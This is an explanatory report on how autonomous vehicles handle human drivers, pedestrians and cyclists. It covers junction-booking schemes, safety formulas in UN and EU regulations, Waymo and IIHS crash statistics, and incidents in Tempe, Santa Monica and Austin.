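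The comparison also favours the hybrid scheme because the ordinary lights it was compared with ran on a fixed timetable, while the lights at many busy junctions respond to traffic. *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles* (Parks-Young and Sharon, 2022) modelled three real junctions in Utah with recorded traffic levels and found that the original hybrid scheme did worse than responsive lights until most vehicles were AVs. One reason is that AVs often got stuck behind human drivers.

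They therefore adapted the scheme to work with responsive lights. If a green light could last between 5 and 12 seconds, the manager treats it as green for the full 12. This version significantly reduced total delay once more than 15% of vehicles were AVs, and never increased it.

Safety still depends on how fast human drivers go and whether they change lanes. In one example, the sensors are 250 metres from the junction and the manager refuses any booking that ends ten or more seconds ahead, assuming that nobody drives faster than 90 kilometres an hour. A driver travelling at 120 would reach the junction 7.5 seconds after passing the sensors, so the manager could grant a conflicting booking before they detected her. To stop drivers changing lanes after the sensor has counted them, Parks-Young and Sharon suggest a physical barrier.

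Giving AVs more freedom than drivers can also backfire. Suppose two AVs face each other, both waiting to turn left, and each has a human driver behind it. The manager's data show that each lane contains a driver but not which car has the driver, so it keeps both lanes' paths clear and lets neither AV turn. All four vehicles then wait until the lights change.

### A proof that includes human drivers

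Liu, Hsieh and Kumar (2018), in *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles*, prove that their scheme prevents collisions in any mixture of AVs and human-driven cars. The human drivers in their model respond more slowly than AVs, brake less hard and may change speed at any moment, but they must obey the lights and keep a safe distance from the car in front.

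The manager allows for drivers who can't stop when the light changes. It calculates the distance that a driver needs as

s = v²/(2b) + v_max T + s_min

where v is her speed, b her hardest braking, v_max the speed limit, T her response time and s_min an allowance for the size of the vehicle. At 50 kilometres an hour, with b = 6 metres per second squared, T = 1.5 seconds and s_min = 5 metres, s is about 42 metres. If she is 30 metres away when the light turns amber, the manager holds the amber until she has gone through, and grants no booking that conflicts with her path. If she is 60 metres away, the proof requires her to stop. A driver who speeds up to beat the red light is outside it.

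The scheme also protects drivers behind an AV, which the basic rules of RSS do not require. An AV with a human-driven car behind it brakes no harder than a person could, so that the driver can stop too. This limit would be dangerous near pedestrians, whom the model leaves out. At 50 kilometres an hour, an AV that can brake at 8 metres per second squared stops in 12 metres, but would need 16 metres if it were limited to 6 metres per second squared.

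Liu and colleagues give up much of the efficiency of booking individual tiles, because their manager doesn't let an AV start across another vehicle's path until that vehicle has left the junction, even if the two would reach the crossing point seconds apart. They report no simulation, so the added delay is unknown. Their proof also doesn't show that every vehicle eventually gets through.

### Adding pedestrians and cyclists

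Dresner and Stone recognise that pedestrians and cyclists must also be able to cross. They propose push buttons that would signal to the manager that someone is waiting and start a crossing phase long enough for them to cross. In their view, adding pedestrians and cyclists "follows naturally" from adding drivers. But their mixed-traffic simulations contain only vehicles, as do Sharon and Stone's, so neither measures how much longer vehicles would wait because of these crossings.

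A rough calculation suggests that stopping traffic for pedestrians would add a lot of delay. A road with three 3.5-metre lanes each way is 21 metres wide, so a pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second needs 17.5 seconds to cross it. If the manager stops all vehicles for 20 seconds in every minute, a third of them arrive during a crossing phase and wait ten seconds on average. The average delay across all vehicles is then 3.3 seconds, before counting the time that queues take to clear. That is more than nine times the 0.35 seconds in the simulation with only AVs.

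A pedestrian who could start only when the phase began would wait 30 seconds on average. Running the phase every 30 seconds would halve her wait, but vehicles would be stopped for two thirds of the time. The manager could reduce vehicle delays by letting through vehicles whose paths cross no occupied crossing, or by skipping the phase when nobody had pressed the button, though on a busy shopping street somebody probably would have. A booking junction could still do better than ordinary lights there, but the near-zero delays apply only to places without pedestrians.

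Cyclists on the road would use the same lights as drivers, but they take longer to clear the junction. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 21 metres in 1.5 seconds, while a cyclist at 18 kilometres an hour takes 4.2 seconds. A yellow light timed for cars could end while a cyclist was still in the middle, and the junction manager would then release her tiles to AVs.

The lane sensors in the hybrid scheme create a further risk. Sharon and Stone's claim that the manager can never mistake a human driver for an AV is true only if the sensors count every vehicle. If a sensor misses a bicycle, the numbers match and the manager treats the lane as free of people. It could then let an AV cross in front of a cyclist who has a green light. A camera that reliably detected bicycles would prevent this.

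### Different laws for AVs and human drivers

In *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow of Human-Driven Vehicles*, Kraicer, Haddad and colleagues (2025) propose "hybrid traffic laws", under which AVs and human drivers follow partly different rules. They assume only that AVs will obey complicated rules that may change from minute to minute, not that AVs drive better than people.

One example is a restricted lane for buses and for AVs carrying enough people. Human drivers may not use it, however full their cars are, because the number of occupants is hard to check and drivers may cheat. Every minute, the system compares the speed in the lane with a target. It raises the minimum number of people per AV by one if traffic is too slow, and lowers it if traffic is fast enough.

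Kraicer and colleagues tested this in the traffic simulator SUMO, using traffic levels from a road in Tel Aviv. On a simplified two-lane road, the left lane was restricted for about 500 metres before the two lanes merged into one. A more realistic version narrowed from five lanes to three. The table gives the average delay per person in seconds. The changing minimum used a target speed of 24 metres per second.

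| Rule and road | Lane for buses only | 10% AVs | 50% AVs | 100% AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any occupied AV allowed, simple road, lightest demand | 622 | 64 | 1,139 | 1,284 |
| Changing minimum, simple road, lightest demand | 622 | 73 | 266 | 316 |
| Changing minimum, simple road, heaviest demand | 12,509 | 9,705 | 11,721 | 11,902 |
| Changing minimum, realistic road | 1,153 | 1,027 | 1,107 | 1,129 |

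With 10% AVs, the reduction was 88% on the simple road but only 11% on the realistic one. When the simulation included a nearby junction, opening the lane to everyone worked best. The delay of nearly three and a half hours at the heaviest demand means that the simulated road was severely overloaded, and vehicles did most of their waiting before they reached it.

The study measures delay, not collisions. The restricted lane keeps most human drivers away from the AVs for 500 metres, but drivers in the left lane have to move over where the restriction begins, and the AVs have to merge with them where it ends. An AV leaving the restricted lane would therefore encounter the unsafe lane changes that Esterle and colleagues found at merging sections.

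A driver may also enter the lane illegally. Suppose an AV is travelling in the lane at 24 metres per second, beside a queue moving at 5 metres per second, and a driver pulls out in front of it without speeding up. If the AV takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 40 metres to avoid hitting her. A number-plate camera could identify her for a fine but would not stop her from pulling out.

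A barrier along the AV lane would stop human drivers from entering it partway, but every lane change would then happen at the barrier's ends. That is probably still an improvement, because a designer can lower the speed limit and add sensors more easily at two known places than along the whole road. At a junction, however, the paths of AVs and drivers have to cross, so the barrier must stop there. Pedestrians would also need a way across the lane. A bridge would keep them out of the AVs' path if they used it, but some would probably climb the barrier to avoid the longer walk.

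## What do laws and regulators require when a person does something unexpected?

Barriers and fines may discourage drivers from pulling out in front of an AV, but some will still do it, and people occasionally walk across motorways. Regulators have to decide which of the resulting crashes the AV must avoid. Most start from a general duty of care, similar to the one behind RSS. More detailed rules turn parts of that duty into conditions that engineers can test.

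### A duty of care with a formula in it

The best-developed example is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use and that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A person in the driver's seat must take over on request, so the car is not an AV in the strict sense, but until then the system does all the driving, at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. However, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, notes that some carmakers have recently paused these systems because of cost, weak demand and the narrow range of roads where they can be used.

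The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any other collision if it can do so safely and without causing another, which is almost word for word the fifth rule of RSS. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manual car driven competently and carefully.

For a driver who cuts in, the duty becomes a formula. Time to collision (TTC) is how long two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. The system must avoid a collision whenever

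TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds presumably allows for the delay before the brakes act fully. The clock starts when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. Its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

If the system is driving at 60 kilometres an hour and a car doing 40 cuts in ahead of it, the difference in speed is 5.6 metres per second. The threshold is then 0.81 seconds to collision, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the gap is longer, the system must not hit the car. This condition applies only after someone has cut in, a case the 2011 motorway proof did not cover if the driver had cut in without checking.

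The clause on cutting in assumes that the driver who cuts in then holds her speed. Another clause requires the system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. Neither clause covers a driver who cuts in 5 metres ahead and then brakes for a dog, so only the general duty applies.

### The skilled driver

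A crash counts as preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. An annex to Regulation 157 offers two simulated drivers as guidance.

The first driver can only brake. He notices the other car when its centre is more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. He takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared. In the example above, he needs a gap of about 10 metres when the other car begins to drift. If that car is 1.8 metres wide, in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and moves sideways at 1 metre per second, it reaches the point where the formula starts measuring time about 0.8 seconds later, when the gap is 5.7 metres. The formula is slightly stricter, because the system has to cope with a gap of 4.5 metres at that point.

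If the other car drifts across at half that speed, the simulated driver has twice as long to notice and avoids the crash, even if the gap is under 2 metres when the timing starts. The formula would not require the system to avoid this crash, but the general duty would, because a skilled driver would have prevented it.

The second simulated driver compares the gap with a safe distance much like the one in RSS and slows early, in anticipation of a conflict. It brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared for comfort and up to 6 if necessary. With the same two cars, it would begin to slow when the other was up to about 42 metres ahead, provided the other car was moving sideways fast enough to end up in its path.

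Under the regulation, manufacturers can take guidance from either model, and automated systems are expected to avoid some crashes that neither simulated driver could. This is a demanding standard compared with average driving, because neither simulated driver is ever distracted by a phone. But the models cover only three situations, none involving a pedestrian: another car cuts in, moves out to reveal an obstacle, or brakes.

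### A pedestrian on the motorway

Pedestrians are banned from the roads that Regulation 157 covers, but the regulation still requires the driving system to avoid hitting a person who crosses illegally. This applies when the person is in plain view, is walking at up to 5 kilometres an hour and would meet the car within 20 centimetres of its centre line, and the car is travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

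At 60 kilometres an hour, a car with the same brakes and delay as in the cut-in formula needs 29 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds without braking. In that time the pedestrian walks 2.4 metres. If the car is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, she is still about 70 centimetres outside the lane when the system has to react. A system that waited until she stepped into the lane would hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour, unless it braked harder than the formula assumes. So the test requires some prediction. A system using the reachable sets of Koschi and colleagues would pass, because the sets include the road once a person walking at that speed is within 1.6 metres of it.

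Unlike the cut-in clause, this clause has no minimum warning time. Read literally, it requires the system to avoid hitting a person who steps out one metre ahead, which no brakes could do. Above 60 kilometres an hour, the system only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision", so at 130 there is no fixed requirement to avoid hitting the person.

The regulation has a stricter requirement for dealing with speeding drivers. Before changing lane, a system that detects no vehicle behind it in the next lane must assume that there is one just beyond the range of its sensors. It must also assume that this vehicle is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour over the limit, up to a maximum of 160, and the lane change must not force the vehicle to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 100 where the limit is 120 therefore needs sensors that reach at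 least 65 metres back. Under RSS, an AV may assume that hidden road users keep to a reasonable speed, and the regulation sets a figure for that speed in this situation.

### Rules for towns

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers AVs in the strict sense. These vehicles may carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, or park themselves. Most can be sold only in small numbers. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that the exemptions they rely on end at 1,500 registrations of a type per year, and it lifts that limit first for self-parking cars.

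| Who does what | What the AV must do |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian in view crosses at up to 5 km/h | Avoid a collision, at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| A cyclist in view crosses at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision, at speeds up to 60 km/h |
| Either of them crosses faster than that | Avoid a collision if it still can, otherwise reduce the harm |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstacle | Reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |
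| A car or cyclist cuts in | Avoid a collision above a set TTC, such as 0.71 seconds when closing at 20 km/h |
| Anyone is in the path of a car that is parking itself | Avoid every collision in the direction of travel |

These duties apply whether or not the person had the right to be there. The speeds are low, however. Koschi and Althoff's default limit for a pedestrian is 2 metres per second, or about 7 kilometres an hour, so someone hurrying for a bus may already fall in the third row.

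The rule in the fourth row allows some collisions with people. If a child runs out from behind a van, an AV travelling at 50 kilometres an hour complies if it slows to 30 before hitting her. With the brakes and delays that the European Commission assumes for cutting-in vehicles, that takes about 14 metres. If the child appears 10 metres ahead, only an AV that had already slowed to about 38 kilometres an hour could comply. The rule does not specify how far ahead she appears, but refers manufacturers to the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. How strict the rule is therefore depends largely on the test scenario.

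A car that parks itself must avoid hitting a child, even if the child was hidden from view. This requirement is close to passive safety. Regulators can demand it because such a car may go no faster than 30 kilometres an hour, and it is acceptable for it to move very slowly.

The rules for turning across oncoming traffic are stricter than either method applied earlier to the same junction. An approaching driver with priority should not have to slow down. If traffic is too dense for that, her time to the point where the paths cross must never fall below a threshold, based on a response time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared. At 50 kilometres an hour, she would need 53 metres to stop, a distance she travels in 3.8 seconds at that speed. If the AV takes four seconds to clear her lane and the threshold applies throughout, she has to be 7.8 seconds away when it starts, or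 about 108 metres. RSS would have allowed the turn at 47 metres, and Koschi and Althoff's reachable sets at 66. If the threshold applied only when the AV set off, 53 metres would be enough.

The rules also prohibit an AV from ranking people outside it below its passengers or weighing lives by personal characteristics, and the AV should take account of how vulnerable each road user is. For example, a shuttle with standing passengers need only brake at 2.4 metres per second squared for a car that cuts in, because harder braking could throw the passengers over, but it must brake at 6 metres per second squared for a pedestrian or cyclist.

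The benchmark here is slightly less strict than in Regulation 157. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, but the definition does not specify a careful or competent driver. The European Commission suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible target. This target would cover all behaviour, expected or not, but a small fleet would need decades to show that it had met it.

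### The new UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules were not yet binding in early December. A treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft rules, numbered 185. They become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

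*UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, gives the central principle that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users. The method differs from Regulation 157's. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

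So a manufacturer will have to argue, with evidence, that its AV copes with the pedestrians it is likely to meet, and an official will judge the argument. The argument can cover pedestrians for whom nobody has written a formula, such as a running child or a person in a wheelchair. But because officials judge it, two authorities could disagree about the same AV. Britain has already pointed out that some of the requirements have no instructions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

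Under a proposal from SAE in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), if an AV has a collision during the manufacturer's road tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the software contributed, show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. For later collisions, the law of the country determines blame, so a pedestrian's own mistake may count for more in one country than in another.

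Japan has also proposed a lamp to show that software is driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in surveys in four countries, about 70% of people wanted an outward sign of this kind. In the crossing game, the lamp would help a pedestrian predict what the vehicle will do and also show her which vehicles she can safely step in front of.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An AV must also travel legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The Act has no separate figures for pedestrians or cyclists. The rules for how an AV should treat them at a junction come mostly from the Highway Code.

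No American federal rule specifies how an AV must drive near a pedestrian. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, has voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation on updating that guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The proposed chapters include driving competence and obeying the laws of different states. Comments stay open for a year, so a final version will not come soon, and it would still be voluntary.

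State traffic law sets requirements for these situations. In California, drivers must give way to pedestrians at marked crossings and at junctions. Pedestrians may not step suddenly into the path of a vehicle that is too close to stop, but drivers must still take due care around those who do, and around those who cross elsewhere. Since 2023, police may stop a jaywalker only if there is an immediate danger of a collision, so AV developers should expect plenty of jaywalking there. Drivers must also leave cyclists at least three feet when overtaking. A 2024 law lets police send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These rules protect people who make mistakes, but the statute does not define due care as a distance in metres.

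### Priority for those who can be hurt most

Britain changed its Highway Code in January 2022. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) examined the changes while they were still proposals. One was a hierarchy of road users, in which those who can do the most harm carry the most responsibility for reducing danger. Another was that drivers and riders should give way at a junction to pedestrians waiting to cross, as well as those already crossing. A third gave cyclists going straight ahead priority over vehicles turning across them.

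A rule model therefore has to distinguish a cyclist from a human-driven car, which Schwammberger and Alves's model does not do.

The condition for giving way must change too. In the temporal-logic version of Rule 170, it becomes

□ (watch(AV, JC, RU) ∧ (cross(RU, JC) **∨ wait(RU, JC)**) → give-way(AV, JC))

This change looks small, but it is not clear who counts as "waiting". Ricci and colleagues ask whether a person who walks up to a junction, clearly meaning to cross, is already waiting and so does not have to stop first. If so, the formula for a pedestrian ahead in the spatial logic could stay the same, but the software would have to place the pedestrian's dot on the road sooner.

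The new formula can also leave the AV stuck. If the pedestrian at the kerb of the side road is waiting for a friend, the AV gives way for as long as she stands there. A human driver would stop, see that she was not moving, and go. A designer could copy this by ending the AV's duty to give way after she has had a few seconds to set off, though no rule specifies how many. The AV would then creep forward in case she changed her mind.

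The duty is also worded as a "should" rather than a "must". According to Ricci and colleagues, breaking a "must" rule is an offence, while breaking a "should" rule is only something a court may take into account. They found only two "must" rules about pedestrians and cyclists.

### Breaking a rule to protect someone

An AV will sometimes have to choose between obeying the law and protecting people. *Ethics of automated vehicles*, by Reed and colleagues, considers speeding and driving onto the pavement. It argues that present traffic rules do not suit AVs, but that a separate set of rules for them would also be wrong. It proposes that governments, with help from citizens, instead define "ethical goal functions" that score possible outcomes. The AV would then pick the action with the best expected score, even if that breaks a rule.

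Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind an AV in a narrow street, and the AV could save it 30 seconds by mounting the pavement at walking pace. If the delay adds 1 in 10,000 to the patient's risk of dying, and the chance of seriously hurting someone on the pavement is 1 in 100,000, a function that weighs the two harms equally would have the AV mount the pavement. But if the AV has failed to detect a doorway and the real chance is 1 in 5,000, moving is more dangerous than waiting. The decision depends on an estimate that nobody outside the AV can check at the time, including a person coming out of the doorway, who has good reason to expect no cars on the pavement.

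The proposal has advantages, since a public function would force a government to state its priorities openly, and regions could choose different functions and revise them later. It would also let manufacturers vary their cars' behaviour to suit their brands, but this is harder to defend if it affects how close a car passes to a cyclist.

Regulators have so far preferred short lists of exceptions. Regulation 157 lets a car cross a lane marking to avoid a collision, to get round an obstacle, or to open a path for emergency vehicles where the law or the "common practise" of other drivers calls for it. California's 2018 rules made a broader exception, requiring driverless cars to be designed to obey the traffic code except where breaking it was necessary for safety. The Law Commissions, which advised on the British legislation, asked whether AVs should ever mount the pavement, speed or edge through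 a group of pedestrians, and received very mixed answers. For pavements and pedestrians, a short list seems the better choice for now, because people on foot can learn a few exceptions but cannot predict what a car will do if it chooses its actions by optimisation.

Ricci and colleagues criticize developers and lawyers for concentrating on rare exceptions. They argue that the public wants to know how an AV will overtake a cyclist or treat someone at a side road, where the ordinary rules are already unclear.

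### Obeying every rule among people who don't

Botham and Ellims (2020), in *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, question whether an AV that follows the rules of the road always drives safely. They first discuss how hard it is to define even a lane in terms a machine can use. They then work out what could happen if AVs applied two well-formed rules among human drivers.

The 2022 change illustrates the problem. An AV is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, about to turn, with a driver 10 metres behind it. Its software is late to classify a pedestrian as waiting to cross, and the AV brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, so to avoid a crash she would have to brake at about 18 metres per second squared, harder than any ordinary car can. She was too close, and the AV gave way as it should under the Code, but they still crash.

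If the AV had recognised the pedestrian sooner and braked at 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind could have stopped by braking at 2.6. The AV complies with the rule about pedestrians in both cases, but only the earlier braking allows for the driver behind. Rules can include such allowances. Regulation 157 already requires a system that has lost its following distance because a driver cut in to restore it without harsh braking, except in an emergency. But someone has to foresee each situation and write the allowance into the rules.

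## What has driving on public roads shown?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and announced its newest figures in September (Waymo, 2026).

The human baseline comes from police crash records and annual mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because a dense city centre has more crashes per mile than a suburb. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police. A crash counts if it injures anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault.

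| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
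| All injury crashes | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on the counts. It treats the expected numbers as exact, so the true intervals are a little wider.

The reductions are largest where the AV's own driving has the most influence and smallest where others can drive into it. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most rear-end crashes the AV is the car in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all operators and found that another vehicle hit the AV about eight times for every time the AV hit the car ahead. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. This fits the formal rules, which give an AV little control over the car behind.

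Jang also compared the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in the junction example, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, but Waymo's figures for junctions also suggest a reduction.

### A smaller independent study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used Waymo's mileage figures but read the crash reports themselves and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes from all operators, only 22% met this standard or might have. Of that 22%, 64 crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles by the end of 2024.

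| Crashes serious enough to report | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |
| Waymo car hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another car hit the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |

The intervals for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists contain 1, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the human ones. The study therefore supports the overall reduction, but only Waymo's analysis supports the strong results for people outside cars. Other researchers can check that analysis because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted.

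Nobody can do the same for the other American fleets in the study because, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

### How far to trust the comparison

Differences in reporting probably don't explain the result. If Waymo dropped its correction for crashes that people fail to report, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to about 74% overall and from 93% to 89% for pedestrians.

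The choice of area for the human baseline matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction in reportable crashes of all severities. Part of the gap probably comes from the baseline, since Teoh and colleagues' figures for human drivers cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo drove mostly in the crowded city. Waymo's cities also get little snow, and its baseline doesn't adjust for the time of day.

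Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often sufficiently serious crashes injure someone. Empty cars shouldn't affect the pedestrian figures much, because the injured person is outside the car.

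When Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police records also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched, so the comparison is fair, but it would miss a crash in which an AV startled one driver into hitting another.

Waymo's human baseline is also an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. Regulators in Britain and at the UN ask for the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is harder to meet. Waymo hasn't calculated a crash rate for careful and competent drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

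Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, as Waymo acknowledges. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

Finally, both comparisons depend on crash reports that the operators write. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify who had struck whom from these accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the AV had done the striking. The model's classification matched in only 7, apparently because the company's wording suggested otherwise. Judgements about individual crashes often depend on who struck whom, though Waymo's totals don't.

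### Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crossing

Averages don't show why an AV hit somebody. Its sensors may have failed to detect or recognise the person, or its software may have lacked a rule for the situation or made a wrong assumption about how people would behave. Another person may also have caused a collision that the AV could not have prevented.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents.

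The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she had not yet reached its lane. Fortune (2019), quoting the investigators, reports that the software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. According to Streetsblog USA (2019), it switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* explains that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. The alarm for the person supervising the car sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

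The sensors detected something in good time. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 93 metres in 5.6 seconds, and it needs only 29 metres to stop with the brakes and delay assumed in the UN's motorway rules. The software had trouble predicting where she would go. Software predicts different movements for different kinds of object, and a vehicle normally stays in its lane.

The investigators traced this to the design, which "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its classification relied on the assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, and she was not at one.

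The software would have been safer if it had assumed that any unidentified object could move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, rather than relying on a label. Its prediction would then have included her path, whether it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown.

The main design fault was therefore a wrong assumption about behaviour, and unstable classification made it worse. The investigators examined how the system worked, and the record supports this conclusion. Police also found that the supervisor had been watching a television programme, and the NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

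### Cruise: after the first impact

In 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car dragged her and probably injured her further, according to Teoh and colleagues. Cruise ended its driverless service that October.

Another driver caused the first impact, and a person thrown in front of a moving car may leave it no room to stop. But the dragging happened after contact, and the safety proofs described earlier deal only with preventing a collision. They don't cover whether the AV should stay put or pull over afterward, so a designer has to add a rule for this, such as not moving again until it is certain that nobody is under the car.

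Teoh and colleagues' short account supports blaming another driver for the first impact and the AV for at least part of what followed. It does not show whether the software failed to detect the woman under the car or detected her but had no suitable rule.

NHTSA later reached a settlement with Cruise because the company had failed to report the crash fully. Statistics based on operators' crash reports depend on those reports being complete.

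### Santa Monica: a child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

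No sensor on the car could have detected a child completely hidden by the SUV, so the AV should be judged on whether its speed was right given that a child might be there. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out 10 metres ahead, the AV could stop in time at 30 kilometres an hour but not at 36.

RSS lets an AV assume that a hidden child will not run out. If the Waymo car made that assumption on a street full of children, the fault was a wrong assumption about behaviour. If it had already slowed as much as could reasonably be expected, the collision may have been unavoidable. It is too early to say which, because NHTSA's opening record describes the scene but contains no finding, and the NTSB has opened its own investigation.

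### School buses: a rule about children nobody can see yet

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. The rule protects children who may step out from in front of the bus, where an approaching driver cannot see them, or run across the road to catch it.

This makes the rule different from giving way to a pedestrian, because an AV that waited only for people it had detected would drive on when the road looked empty. The law treats the bus as a sign that a child may be nearby, much as Koschi and Althoff's software adds phantom pedestrians where real ones could be hidden. But the software needs a map to place them, while the bus driver signals when and where children may appear.

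Waymo's cars did recognise that they had to stop. The trouble was that they didn't stay stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before it had switched off its lights or withdrawn its arm. Two formulas show how small the difference can look to a programmer:

□ (reach(AV, Bus) ∧ signal(Bus) → stop(AV))

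□ (signal(Bus) → ¬pass(AV, Bus))

The first requires the AV to stop when it reaches a signalling bus, so an AV that stops for two seconds and then drives past satisfies it. The second forbids passing while the bus is signalling, as the law does. Waymo's software is certainly more complicated than either, and the recall report mentions features meant to keep the AV from holding up priority vehicles, so one rule may have overridden another.

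NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency began investigating in October 2025 after media reports. By then, schools in Austin had begun collecting such cases, and they eventually documented 19. They asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025).

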